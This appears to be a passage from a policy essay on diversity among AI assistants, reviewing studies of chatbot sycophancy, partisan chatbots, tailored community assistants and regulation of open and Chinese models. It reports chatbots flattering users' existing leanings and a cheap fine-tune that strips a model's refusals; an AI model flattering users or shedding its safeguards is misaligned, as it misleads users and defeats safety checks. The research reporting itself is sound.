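In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested this on 1,510 Americans. Each participant did ten of 30 tasks, such as dividing money with a stranger, forecasting a company's earnings or rating a policy that raises both incomes and prices. They first said which way they were leaning. They then talked to a chatbot for up to four minutes on some tasks and decided alone on others.

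The chatbot was sycophantic, since 62 per cent of the considerations it raised supported the way the person was already leaning. Yet it brought people's decisions closer together. Without a chat, the average decisions of people who had leaned in opposite directions were 1.03 standard deviations apart, and the chat reduced that gap by 0.22, or about a fifth. The effect was no weaker for moral tasks than for others. Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann asked to predict the result, 82 per cent expected the chatbot to push people apart.

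The likely explanation is that the other 38 per cent of considerations included things people had overlooked. In tasks with a correct answer, chatting reduced errors by 0.12 standard deviations. A second chatbot, told to make people feel confident in the view they already leaned towards, raised supporting considerations 77 per cent of the time and had no clear effect on the gap. If the trend continued in a straight line, a chatbot that raised only supporting considerations would widen the gap by about 0.2 standard deviations, but the experiment didn't include one.

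This matters for tailored assistants, because a community could ask for one that never mentions opposing views. Conlon and Schwardmann found that people enjoyed the more sycophantic chatbot less and thought it less useful, which suggests that users won't demand ever more flattery. Political agreement may appeal to them more than flattery does. Free Systems' *Don’t Let AI Choose Your Politics For You* cites research in which users preferred chatbots that shared their political views, even though these chatbots left them less informed.

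The tasks also differ from the questions that divide a congregation from a union. Most participants had probably never thought about the tasks before and had no group to be loyal to. And making communities' decisions more alike isn't always good for discovery, because they may then try fewer different things.

### An assistant that disagrees with its own side

In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) studied partisan feeling directly. They asked 1,983 American Democrats and Republicans to choose a political issue and write down their view. Each participant then exchanged up to four rounds of messages with a chatbot that spoke for one of the parties and agreed or disagreed with the participant's view.

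Participants rated their warmth towards each party from 0 to 100. Before the conversation, they rated their own party an average of 47.5 points higher than the other. The table compares three of the groups with people who talked to an agreeable chatbot from their own party. Satisfaction is on a five-point scale.

| Chatbot | Change in the warmth gap | Main reason | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
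| Own party, disagreed | −3.1 | Cooler feelings towards own party | −0.80 |
| Other party, agreed | −5.3 | Warmer feelings towards the other party | −0.28 |
| Other party, disagreed | −3.0 | Warmer feelings towards the other party | −0.71 |

The last result disappeared when Kim and colleagues counted only people who had noticed that the chatbot disagreed with them. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) reports a similar experiment, in which a five-minute chat with a bot that played a typical member of the other party also reduced hostility.

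At least four weeks later, Kim and colleagues found almost no differences between the groups. The exception was that people whose own side's chatbot had disagreed with them still thought their party's views were further from their own, by 3.9 points out of 100, down from 5.4 immediately after the conversation.

These results suggest that if a Lutheran assistant sometimes told its users that it disagreed with the usual Lutheran view, they would learn that Lutherans don't all think alike, and that this lesson might last. It could make life easier for the next dissenter like Benjamin Lay, the Quaker who opposed slavery. But in the experiment, hearing dissent from their own side did not reliably make people feel warmer toward outsiders, and none of the chatbots made people's views on the issue more or less extreme. Showing members where the union agrees with them would probably do more to improve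 their opinion of it than voicing dissent.

Members might also dislike the assistant's dissent, since participants found this the least satisfying of the four conversations. Among Republicans, the conversation had no statistically significant effect on either measure of polarisation. But participants had met these chatbots only minutes earlier, and an assistant they had relied on for years might have more influence. Nobody knows whether repeated dissent would have a lasting effect or just drive users to a more agreeable product.

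### The case that assistants draw views together

The journalist Dylan Matthews, in *Pro-social media*, divides media into those that pull a society's picture of reality apart and those that pull it together. He puts the printing press and social media in the first group. His main example of the second is American television news from the 1950s to the 1990s, when three similar networks supplied most of it. He thinks language models belong in the second group, because their makers train them on similar text and they behave similarly for everyone until a user gives them more context.

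His example is Grok, which belongs to Elon Musk's company. After an American immigration agent shot and killed a driver, Renee Good, people on X asked Grok whether she had been trying to run the agent over. It answered that she had not, which displeased many conservatives in the discussion. Matthews reports that Claude, GPT and Gemini gave similar answers.

Some evidence on political questions also supports him. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) tested six chatbots before the Swedish election and found that their output tended towards the position of the largest party, the Social Democrats. MediaCat's *Will AI calm us all down a bit?* describes an analysis by John Burn-Murdoch of the *Financial Times*, in which the major chatbots nudged simulated users towards the centre. According to a critic in UnHerd, Burn-Murdoch calculated each user's new opinion as 80 per cent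 of the old one plus 20 per cent of the chatbot's. This formula always moves users towards the chatbot's opinion, so the analysis can show what opinions chatbots express but not whether they persuade anyone.

Agreement is weaker when a question calls for a choice between values. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) reports that researchers told Grok and GPT to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 American races. Grok picked the Republican 92 per cent of the time, and GPT picked the Democrat 97 per cent of the time. OpenAI objected that the test used its developer interface and did not reflect what people see in ChatGPT. The models' sources are still a problem for Matthews's argument, because two models with similar training can describe the world differently if they look things up in different places. Grok's searches brought up a Christian conservative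 voter guide in 39 per cent of answers and posts on X in 41 per cent.

Matthews is least sure about sycophancy, and general assistants do adjust to their users. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) found that most of the assistants, except Claude and Grok, went along with users more as the users revealed more of their politics. The effect in ordinary use seems small so far. In the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), 160 Americans asked ChatGPT the same questions with and without its memory of past conversations, just before the 2026 midterm elections. Memory moved the answers towards the user's party by 0.10 standard deviations.

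Matthews also sees a drawback to convergence. In 1961, the head of CBS fired the reporter Howard K. Smith for "editorializing" in favour of the Freedom Riders, who were challenging racial segregation on buses in the South. A few years later, Smith could say the same things without trouble. If an assistant kept everyone within the present consensus, people might find it harder to hear a good moral idea while it was still unpopular.

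### The case that closed communities will last

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, expects some communities to use AI to close themselves off, perhaps permanently. He assumes that AI doesn't take over, that power stays roughly as widely spread as it is now, that people share in the wealth AI creates, and that governments neither forbid closed communities nor force assistants to present other views.

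In the past, a strict religious community had to work hard to keep outside influences away. Parents checked books and films, found like-minded families, and made do with duller novels and weaker textbooks. Shlegeris argues that AI removes most of this work, because it could write thousands of gripping novels that fit the community's values, teach advanced mathematics without mentioning evolution, and read every message a child receives.

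Isolation also limits children's prospects, because those from closed communities often lack the qualifications and contacts to earn a good living. This would matter less if nobody needed to work. Meanwhile, the reasons for isolation would become stronger. Cheap AI could make it worthwhile to study and manipulate ordinary people as closely as swindlers now study the very rich, so parents who feared the outside world would often be right. If medicine also greatly extended life, the elders who made the rules might never hand over power to a younger generation.

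Shlegeris doubts the optimists' reply that people would choose openness if they thought about it carefully. He thinks most people who had to choose between a belief central to their identity and the principle of following the evidence would keep the belief and find another AI.

A better objection is that total isolation is easy to break. One conversation with an honest assistant might be enough to make someone start doubting, and a decent society might ban the sale of products that prevent such conversations. Shlegeris answers that parents would have good reason to let their own AI supervise a child's contact with other chatbots, since many of those chatbots really would try to exploit the child. America already allows homeschooling, and he thinks it would be illiberal for the state to decide how everyone's beliefs should develop.

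His scenario is the third arrangement, in which communities are sealed. But his argument relies on several large changes, and the communities would be less durable if any of them didn't happen. For example, if people still had to earn a living, members would keep meeting outsiders at work.

### Where the two cases conflict

Matthews describes what happens when people ask a general assistant a question with little context, while Shlegeris describes what a determined group could do with an assistant it controls. Both could be right, since most people could move closer together while a minority isolates itself.

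They do differ on how common deliberate tailoring will be. Matthews points out that very few people customise their assistants enough to change the answers much. That is a good argument about individuals, but a pastor or a school could customise an assistant once for a whole community. Members would then get tailored answers by default and have to make an effort to get general ones.

How much such an assistant changed its users would also depend on whether they used other assistants. Someone who asks the church's assistant about prayer and ChatGPT about everything else is still in the first arrangement for most purposes. A child whose school, phone and parents all rely on one assistant is much closer to the third arrangement.

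There is little evidence on which pattern is more common, because no published study appears to have followed the users of a religious or political assistant over time. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) notes that companies privately own much of the data on how people use their chatbots. Outsiders can still compare the products' answers. *ChatGPT and Gemini could be quietly affecting your voting decisions, analysis shows* (Vivek, 2026) reports a test that included the Arya assistant alongside better-known ones. But the answers don't show who uses Arya, what else they use or whether it has changed them.

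The closest available evidence comes from *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent Large Language Models* (2026), an experiment in which participants could pick a left-wing or a right-wing chatbot. In it, 89 per cent of liberals chose the left-wing one and 64 per cent of conservatives chose the right-wing one. So political labels attract people, but more than a third of conservatives chose the other side's chatbot. Choosing a chatbot once in an experiment is also much easier than relying on it for years, and the three communities that wrote constitutions for their own AI hardly used what they produced.

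## What rules on model diversity would do

Laws and government purchasing affect which assistants people can get and what those assistants show them, but they can't make one community take another's ideas seriously. A rule might change how many organisations develop models, how different the models are, or how easily ideas pass between the communities that use them. A rule that helps with one of these may do nothing for the others or make them worse.

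### More developers

Competition authorities can block mergers, break up dominant companies or stop them from forcing their assistants on customers of their other products. But counting companies can overstate how much a break-up increases model diversity. If one company has 70 per cent of users and three others have 10 per cent each, the effective number of models is about 2.6. Splitting the largest company in half would appear to raise this to 4.2, but both halves start with the same model, so the real figure stays at 2.6 until they train different ones.

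*Open-weight* models let many more organisations take part, because their makers publish the weights, the numbers learned in training, for anyone to download, alter and run. In July 2026, 32 companies and industry groups, including Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI, asked American policymakers to support such models. Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) summarises their argument that open weights increase competition, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. Some signatories would also benefit directly. Nvidia, for example, sells the chips that people need to run their own models.

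Open weights are probably the cheapest way for a community to get a deeply tailored assistant, but they can increase the number of products much faster than the number of distinct models. For example, Anysphere built the main model in its coding tool, Cursor, on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), the public learned this only because an independent developer recognised the underlying model.

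The main drawback is the risk to safety, because a maker can't recall a model once people have downloaded it. Bot Mutiny reports an estimate that $4,400 was enough to cut a powerful Chinese model's refusal rate from about 95 per cent to between 3 and 6 per cent. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites a British government estimate that the best open models are only four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. Hedlin proposes that the United States develop safer open models. In 2024 NTIA, an American government agency, recommended monitoring open models and being ready to restrict them if necessary.

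Governments can also pay for public or national models, as Switzerland has done with Apertus. A public model can serve a language with too few speakers to interest a company, but it is expensive, and a future government might use it for propaganda. It would also add little variety if its developers saved money by training it on other models' answers. A funder who wanted a distinctive model could pay for new training material, such as recordings of elderly speakers or the uncatalogued archives of a trade union.

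### Measuring whether models differ

A regulator could directly test how much the leading models differ by giving them all the same questions and publishing how much their errors overlap. The choice of overlap measure matters. Suppose model A gets 10 of 100 questions wrong, and its users want to know whether a second model would help.

| Second model's mistakes | Correlation with A's errors | A's mistakes that it would correct |
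|---|---|---|
| The same 10 | 1 | 0 of 10 |
| The same 10 and 10 others | 0.67 | 0 of 10 |
| Five of the same and five others | 0.44 | 5 of 10 |

A company could move its model from the first row to the second just by making it worse, and a rule that rewarded low correlation would reward this. A published test of how often each model corrects another's mistakes would be harder to exploit, as long as the questions stayed secret so that companies couldn't train on them. It would still be hard to tell a blind spot shared by every model from a hard question unless people answered the same questions. On moral questions with no agreed answers, the test could show only that two models differ.

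Disclosing which base model a product uses would be much cheaper. The chairmen of two committees of the US House of Representatives have recommended an "AI bill of materials" (a list of a product's components) and a standard for recording where models come from. Their purpose is security, but a congregation could also use such a list to learn that its two assistants are versions of the same model. The plan described in The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* would be less useful for this, because it covers only Chinese models and wouldn't reveal that two assistants share an American one.

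### Several answers and second opinions

The legal scholar Michal Shur-Ofry proposes that AI governance include a principle of *multiplicity*, under which systems would show users a range of answers or at least tell them that other answers exist. In one of Shur-Ofry's examples, reported in Hebrew University's *How AI Might Be Narrowing Our Worldview* (2025), ChatGPT was asked for important people of the nineteenth century and gave predictable names such as Lincoln, Darwin and Queen Victoria. Shur-Ofry suggests giving users an easy way to make answers more varied, having enough different systems on the market for users to get a second opinion, and teaching people why models favour popular answers. In *Beyond Transparency*, Shur-Ofry argues that this lack of variety may be particularly serious in Israel because of its distinctive language and culture.

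Some evidence supports showing several answers, since much of the variety in models' metaphors about time came from replies that offered more than one metaphor. The control is less promising because it would raise the model's *temperature*, which sets how random its word choices are. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (Rios-Sialer, 2026) cites research that found raising the temperature increases incoherence more than novelty.

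Rios-Sialer also argues that diversity means little until the people affected say which differences matter to them. Claude 3.5 Haiku, asked for a love story about a nurse, usually wrote about a woman in love with a man. Ten such stories might all have different plots, which would satisfy a reader who cares about plot but not one who cares about which kinds of people are portrayed as nurses.

The order of the answers also matters, because many users will take the first. If an assistant always listed the same path first in the remedy game, all the pairs might follow it and leave the other unexplored. Shuffling the answers would make this less likely. Shuffling is harmless when the answers are equally good, but an assistant shouldn't shuffle answers about drug doses.

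The value of a second opinion depends on which models the user consults. Two opinions are worth 1.13 independent ones if the models' errors have a correlation of 0.77, as in the forecasting study, and 1.79 if the correlation is 0.12, as it was for Claude and Gemini on one set of tasks. So Shur-Ofry's proposal would work much better if users could look up which assistants make different mistakes.

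### Rules that the public writes

Communities can also influence a model's values by writing the principles that its maker trains it to follow. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 1,002 American adults proposed and voted on principles for a chatbot, submitting 1,127 statements and casting 38,252 votes. As with the communities that wrote constitutions for their own AI, software sorted the participants by opinion, here into two groups.

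Each statement's score was the estimated share of the first group that agreed with it multiplied by the estimated share of the second group that did. If 90 per cent of each group agreed, the score was 0.81, above the cut-off of about 0.72. A statement with 99 per cent support in one group and 60 per cent in the other scored 0.59 and failed. If the first group were twice as large as the second, 86 per cent of all participants would have supported that rejected statement.

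*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this process still involves a kind of majority rule. The scoring protects a minority large enough to form its own opinion group, but does little for a handful of dissenters within a group. It also becomes stricter as the number of groups grows. A statement with 90 per cent support in each of five groups would score only 0.59. The method is therefore good at finding principles for a shared assistant that nearly everyone can accept, but it would have rejected Benjamin Lay's opposition to slavery in 1737.

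The model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias than the one trained on the company's own, and performed equally well at language and mathematics. On contentious topics, it tended to reframe the question positively instead of refusing to answer. But Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of how well the model followed its principles, and *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated whether such models follow particular principles.

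A hundred different constitutions might create variety between communities, which a single public constitution doesn't. But if their makers all applied them to the same base model, the constitutions would probably change what the assistants refuse or emphasise more than what the assistants know.

### Systems built from many contributors' models

In *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested ways to combine models that different people had already trained. They wrote to 236 researchers, collected 61 mostly small models and used the best 32 in 14 systems. Some systems sent each question to the model that seemed most suitable. Others had the models revise their answers after reading each other's, or combined the models' parameters.

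The best systems beat Llama 3.1 405B by an average of 17 per cent, although that model has more than twice as many parameters as the 32 contributed models combined. They also solved more than 15 per cent of the problems that every contributed model had failed alone. The strongest single model, given 32 tries, solved less than 4 per cent of them. On a test of identifying the values at stake in a situation, one system scored 77 per cent. The large conventional models scored 54 to 56 per cent, and always giving the most common answer would score about 50 per cent.

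Feng and colleagues tested whether variety was responsible by building systems of eight models each and making the models more varied in different ways.

| What became more varied | Improvement from the least to the most varied group |
|---|---|
| Contributors' countries | 18.8% |
| Contributors' institutions | 18.0% |
| Number of distinct models, with fewer copies | 14.5% |
| Wording and content of answers to open questions | 3.8% |

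So variety helped much more when it was in where the models came from than in how their answers looked, though the groups may have differed in quality too. A government that wants useful variety might do better to fund developers in different places than to reward unusual answers. It also shouldn't choose only the models with the highest scores, because Feng and colleagues found no consistent relationship between how well a model did alone and how much it added to a system.

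This approach could give communities both separate models and regular exchange. A church could keep its own model, contribute a copy to a shared system, and withdraw it later. But the shared system would need protection from bad contributions. In a system that chose one model for each question, accuracy fell by up to 73 per cent when two of the eight models were malicious, because the system sent most questions to those two. A contributor could also take control of such a system by submitting many copies of one model. Systems that used all the models together were more resistant.

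Whoever decided which models to admit would have a lot of power over which communities counted. Feng and colleagues chose the models themselves. Their contributors were all academics, most of the models came from a few base families, and the conventional models in the comparison date from around 2024. The results are encouraging evidence about combining models, but nobody has yet tried the method with unions and churches that distrust each other.

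### Keeping exchange open

The benefits of separate assistants depend on communities exchanging ideas, but few proposals aim at this directly. One option is for assistants to draw on shared factual sources, such as registers of medical trials, court judgments and official statistics. A union and a congregation could then disagree about prisons while using the same reconviction figures. An error in a shared source would reach everyone, so each entry should link to the original evidence and record serious objections.

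Assistants could also translate between communities' vocabularies, which would be easy because language models already do this well. But the people who need a translation can't easily check it, so mistakes are hard to notice. Keeping the original beside the translation would let a second assistant, or a reader who knows both vocabularies, catch them.

Rules for easy switching would let users take their past conversations and settings to another assistant, much as many people can keep their number when they change phone companies. This would help members who wanted to leave their community's assistant, and it would put pressure on bad assistants. But people might also switch to an assistant that matches their politics, and such choices can make models more different from one another.

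The most direct rule would require an assistant to present outsiders' best arguments when a user asks for them. An assistant could comply with a weak version, so the outsiders should judge the result. For example, the union's members could read how the congregation's assistant presents their case and say whether they would endorse it. If assistants had to volunteer these arguments, more people would see them, but users might resent it, as study participants did when a chatbot from their own party disagreed with them.

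Online forums can reward people for finding common ground. *⿻ Plurality & 6pack.care* describes a public consultation that gave more prominence to ideas with support on both sides and had no reply button, so participants could only agree or disagree with a statement. After three weeks they had a set of principles, which later became law. This method settles disputes well but favours ideas that both sides already find acceptable. A forum for discovery would also need a place to show promising ideas that almost nobody likes yet.

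### A neutrality rule for government purchases

In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order on the language models that federal agencies buy. The order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), requires the models to be truthful and ideologically neutral, and not to favour "dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless those judgments are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user". If an agency ends a contract because the seller broke these terms, the seller pays to remove the model.

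The order has little direct effect on the variety of assistants outside government, because it covers only government purchases and says the government should hesitate to regulate what private models do. A progressive union may still use Change Agent, and a conservative church may still use an assistant that shares its views. The order also directs officials to let companies take different approaches.

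The indirect effect could be larger. A company that sells to both agencies and the public might find it cheaper to train one model to the government's standard than maintain two, and its ordinary customers would then get the government's idea of neutrality. That idea may not be neutral, because the order's example of a dogma to avoid is one side's ideology. Brookings asks what being free of such dogmas would mean in practice. If each new administration changed the example, many companies' models might change in the same direction at once.

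The budget office's guidance is milder than the order's title suggests. In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, Vought (2025) tells agencies to request basic documents about each model and a way for users to report violations. For some uses, agencies may also ask for the model's standing instructions, the results of bias tests, and any changes made to satisfy a foreign government. The requirements don't apply to models under a free open-source licence, though agencies should still check those models. The guidance expires after two years unless the budget director extends it. Hickok (2026) criticises it for letting sellers evaluate themselves and for doing too little about existing contracts.

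Disclosure is the part of the guidance most likely to help communities exchange ideas. If outsiders could read an assistant's standing instructions, they could see its biases and allow for them. But under the guidance, only agencies receive these documents. Publishing them, with exceptions for real security risks, would help more than trying to define neutrality.

### Limits on Chinese open models

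In a November report, the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's committee on the Chinese Communist Party warn of a possible dependence on foreign models. They say companies are adopting Chinese open models because they are cheap and good, as companies once adopted Huawei's network equipment. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace that equipment. Bot Mutiny gives the report's figure that Chinese models made up 41 per cent of the past year's downloads from the leading collection of open models.

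The main proposals are recommendations, not law. According to Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, they would bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, test them systematically, and create an American programme for open models. The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models* adds that the chairmen also recommend giving American developers of open models access to federal computers.

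The limits would reduce the choice of models in government work. They might also reduce it elsewhere, since a contractor might drop Chinese models entirely to avoid running two systems. DoorDash told the committees that it made significant use of 25 families of Chinese models and might need six months to replace one. A community that wanted to work for the government could face the same problem if its assistant were built on Alibaba's Qwen.

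It is less clear how much variety would disappear. The report cites a finding by American security agencies that six leading Chinese developers used American models' answers on an industrial scale to train their own models. If that is right, the Chinese models are less distinct than their number suggests. Chinese models also answered surveys of moral values much as American models did. New American open models could replace some of the lost choice, but they would probably share even more training material and assumptions with existing models.

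The limits would also reduce exchange, because people can study and build on foreign models they download. China already restricts exchange in the other direction. Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* says that China's internet regulator must approve every generative AI service and that no leading American model has approval. With limits on both sides, officials in the two countries would increasingly depend on separate models. This would still be much less drastic than the break between scientists in 1914 if researchers could read each other's papers and run each other's models for study.

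The security case against Chinese models doesn't depend on whether they add variety. Some have produced less secure code when a request mentioned politically sensitive subjects. CNAS (2026), an American security think tank, also warns that dependence on Chinese systems gives the Communist Party leverage and spreads its ideology. These are good reasons to keep an untested model out of a power station, but weaker reasons to keep it from a historian who wants to compare how two models describe a war.

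A ban on using Chinese models also doesn't stop criminals from downloading them, and people could remove the safeguards from American open models too. The proposal to test Chinese models has the best chance of helping both safety and discovery, especially if the government published the questions on which those models beat American ones.

### Children in communities with their own assistants

An adult who chooses a religious assistant can usually consult another, but a child may not be able to, particularly if the same assistant teaches lessons and screens messages. Communities have a strong claim to pass on their beliefs, and minorities have good reason to fear a state that decides what their children must hear. China, for example, uses such power to require that AI models reflect "Core Socialist Values".

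The child has a claim too. The United Nations Convention on the Rights of the Child (1989) gives children a right to seek and receive information of all kinds, but requires governments to respect parents' role in guiding them. The United States has not ratified it. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the US Supreme Court let Amish parents take their children out of school after the eighth grade. Justice William Douglas objected in part because the Court had not asked what most of the children wanted.

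A rule could control what a community's assistant says, or it could protect access to other sources. Requiring a Lutheran assistant to give equal time to atheism would intrude on the community and might produce perfunctory, useless answers. A less intrusive rule would guarantee every child some private access to a library, a teacher or a general assistant from outside the community, and forbid the community's assistant from lying about whether other views exist. Shlegeris warns that some outside chatbots may exploit children, so the guarantee should cover only services that have passed a test for exploitation, and the parents' community should have a say in the test.

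Even this would weaken some communities, because some children would leave. But a community that can keep its members only by hiding alternatives from them is also unlikely to learn from its neighbours. Older children have a stronger claim to access than younger ones, so a sensible rule would give them more.

### The cost of keeping many models safe

Suppose each model has a 1 per cent chance each year of a serious flaw that its maker misses. If everyone uses one model, there is a 1 per cent chance that everyone is exposed. With 20 equally used models that fail independently, the chance that at least one has a flaw is 18 per cent, but each flaw reaches only a twentieth of users.

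If a flaw makes a model give bad advice about dementia, the average number of people exposed is the same whether communities share one model or use 20 different ones. Variety then has an advantage, because communities with sound assistants can notice that another community is doing worse. But if the flaw lets a user build a biological weapon, one bad model endangers everybody, and 20 models are about 18 times as dangerous as one.

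This is a reason to apply strict common tests to dangerous capabilities and leave communities free to differ about prayer, politics and manners. Even so, a common safety standard could unintentionally make the models' answers less varied. Rios-Sialer cites several studies in which training models to behave acceptably had this effect. Regulators could check for it by measuring variety before and after safety training.

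Testing would also cost small communities more per user. If a full set of tests cost £1 million, it would add £1 per user to an assistant with a million users and £1,000 per user to one with a thousand. A community could avoid most of this cost by adding only a library or instructions to a model that had already passed, but its assistant would then differ less from others. A publicly funded testing service would help small communities afford larger changes. It could start with retrained open models, because retraining may remove a safeguard without the community realising.
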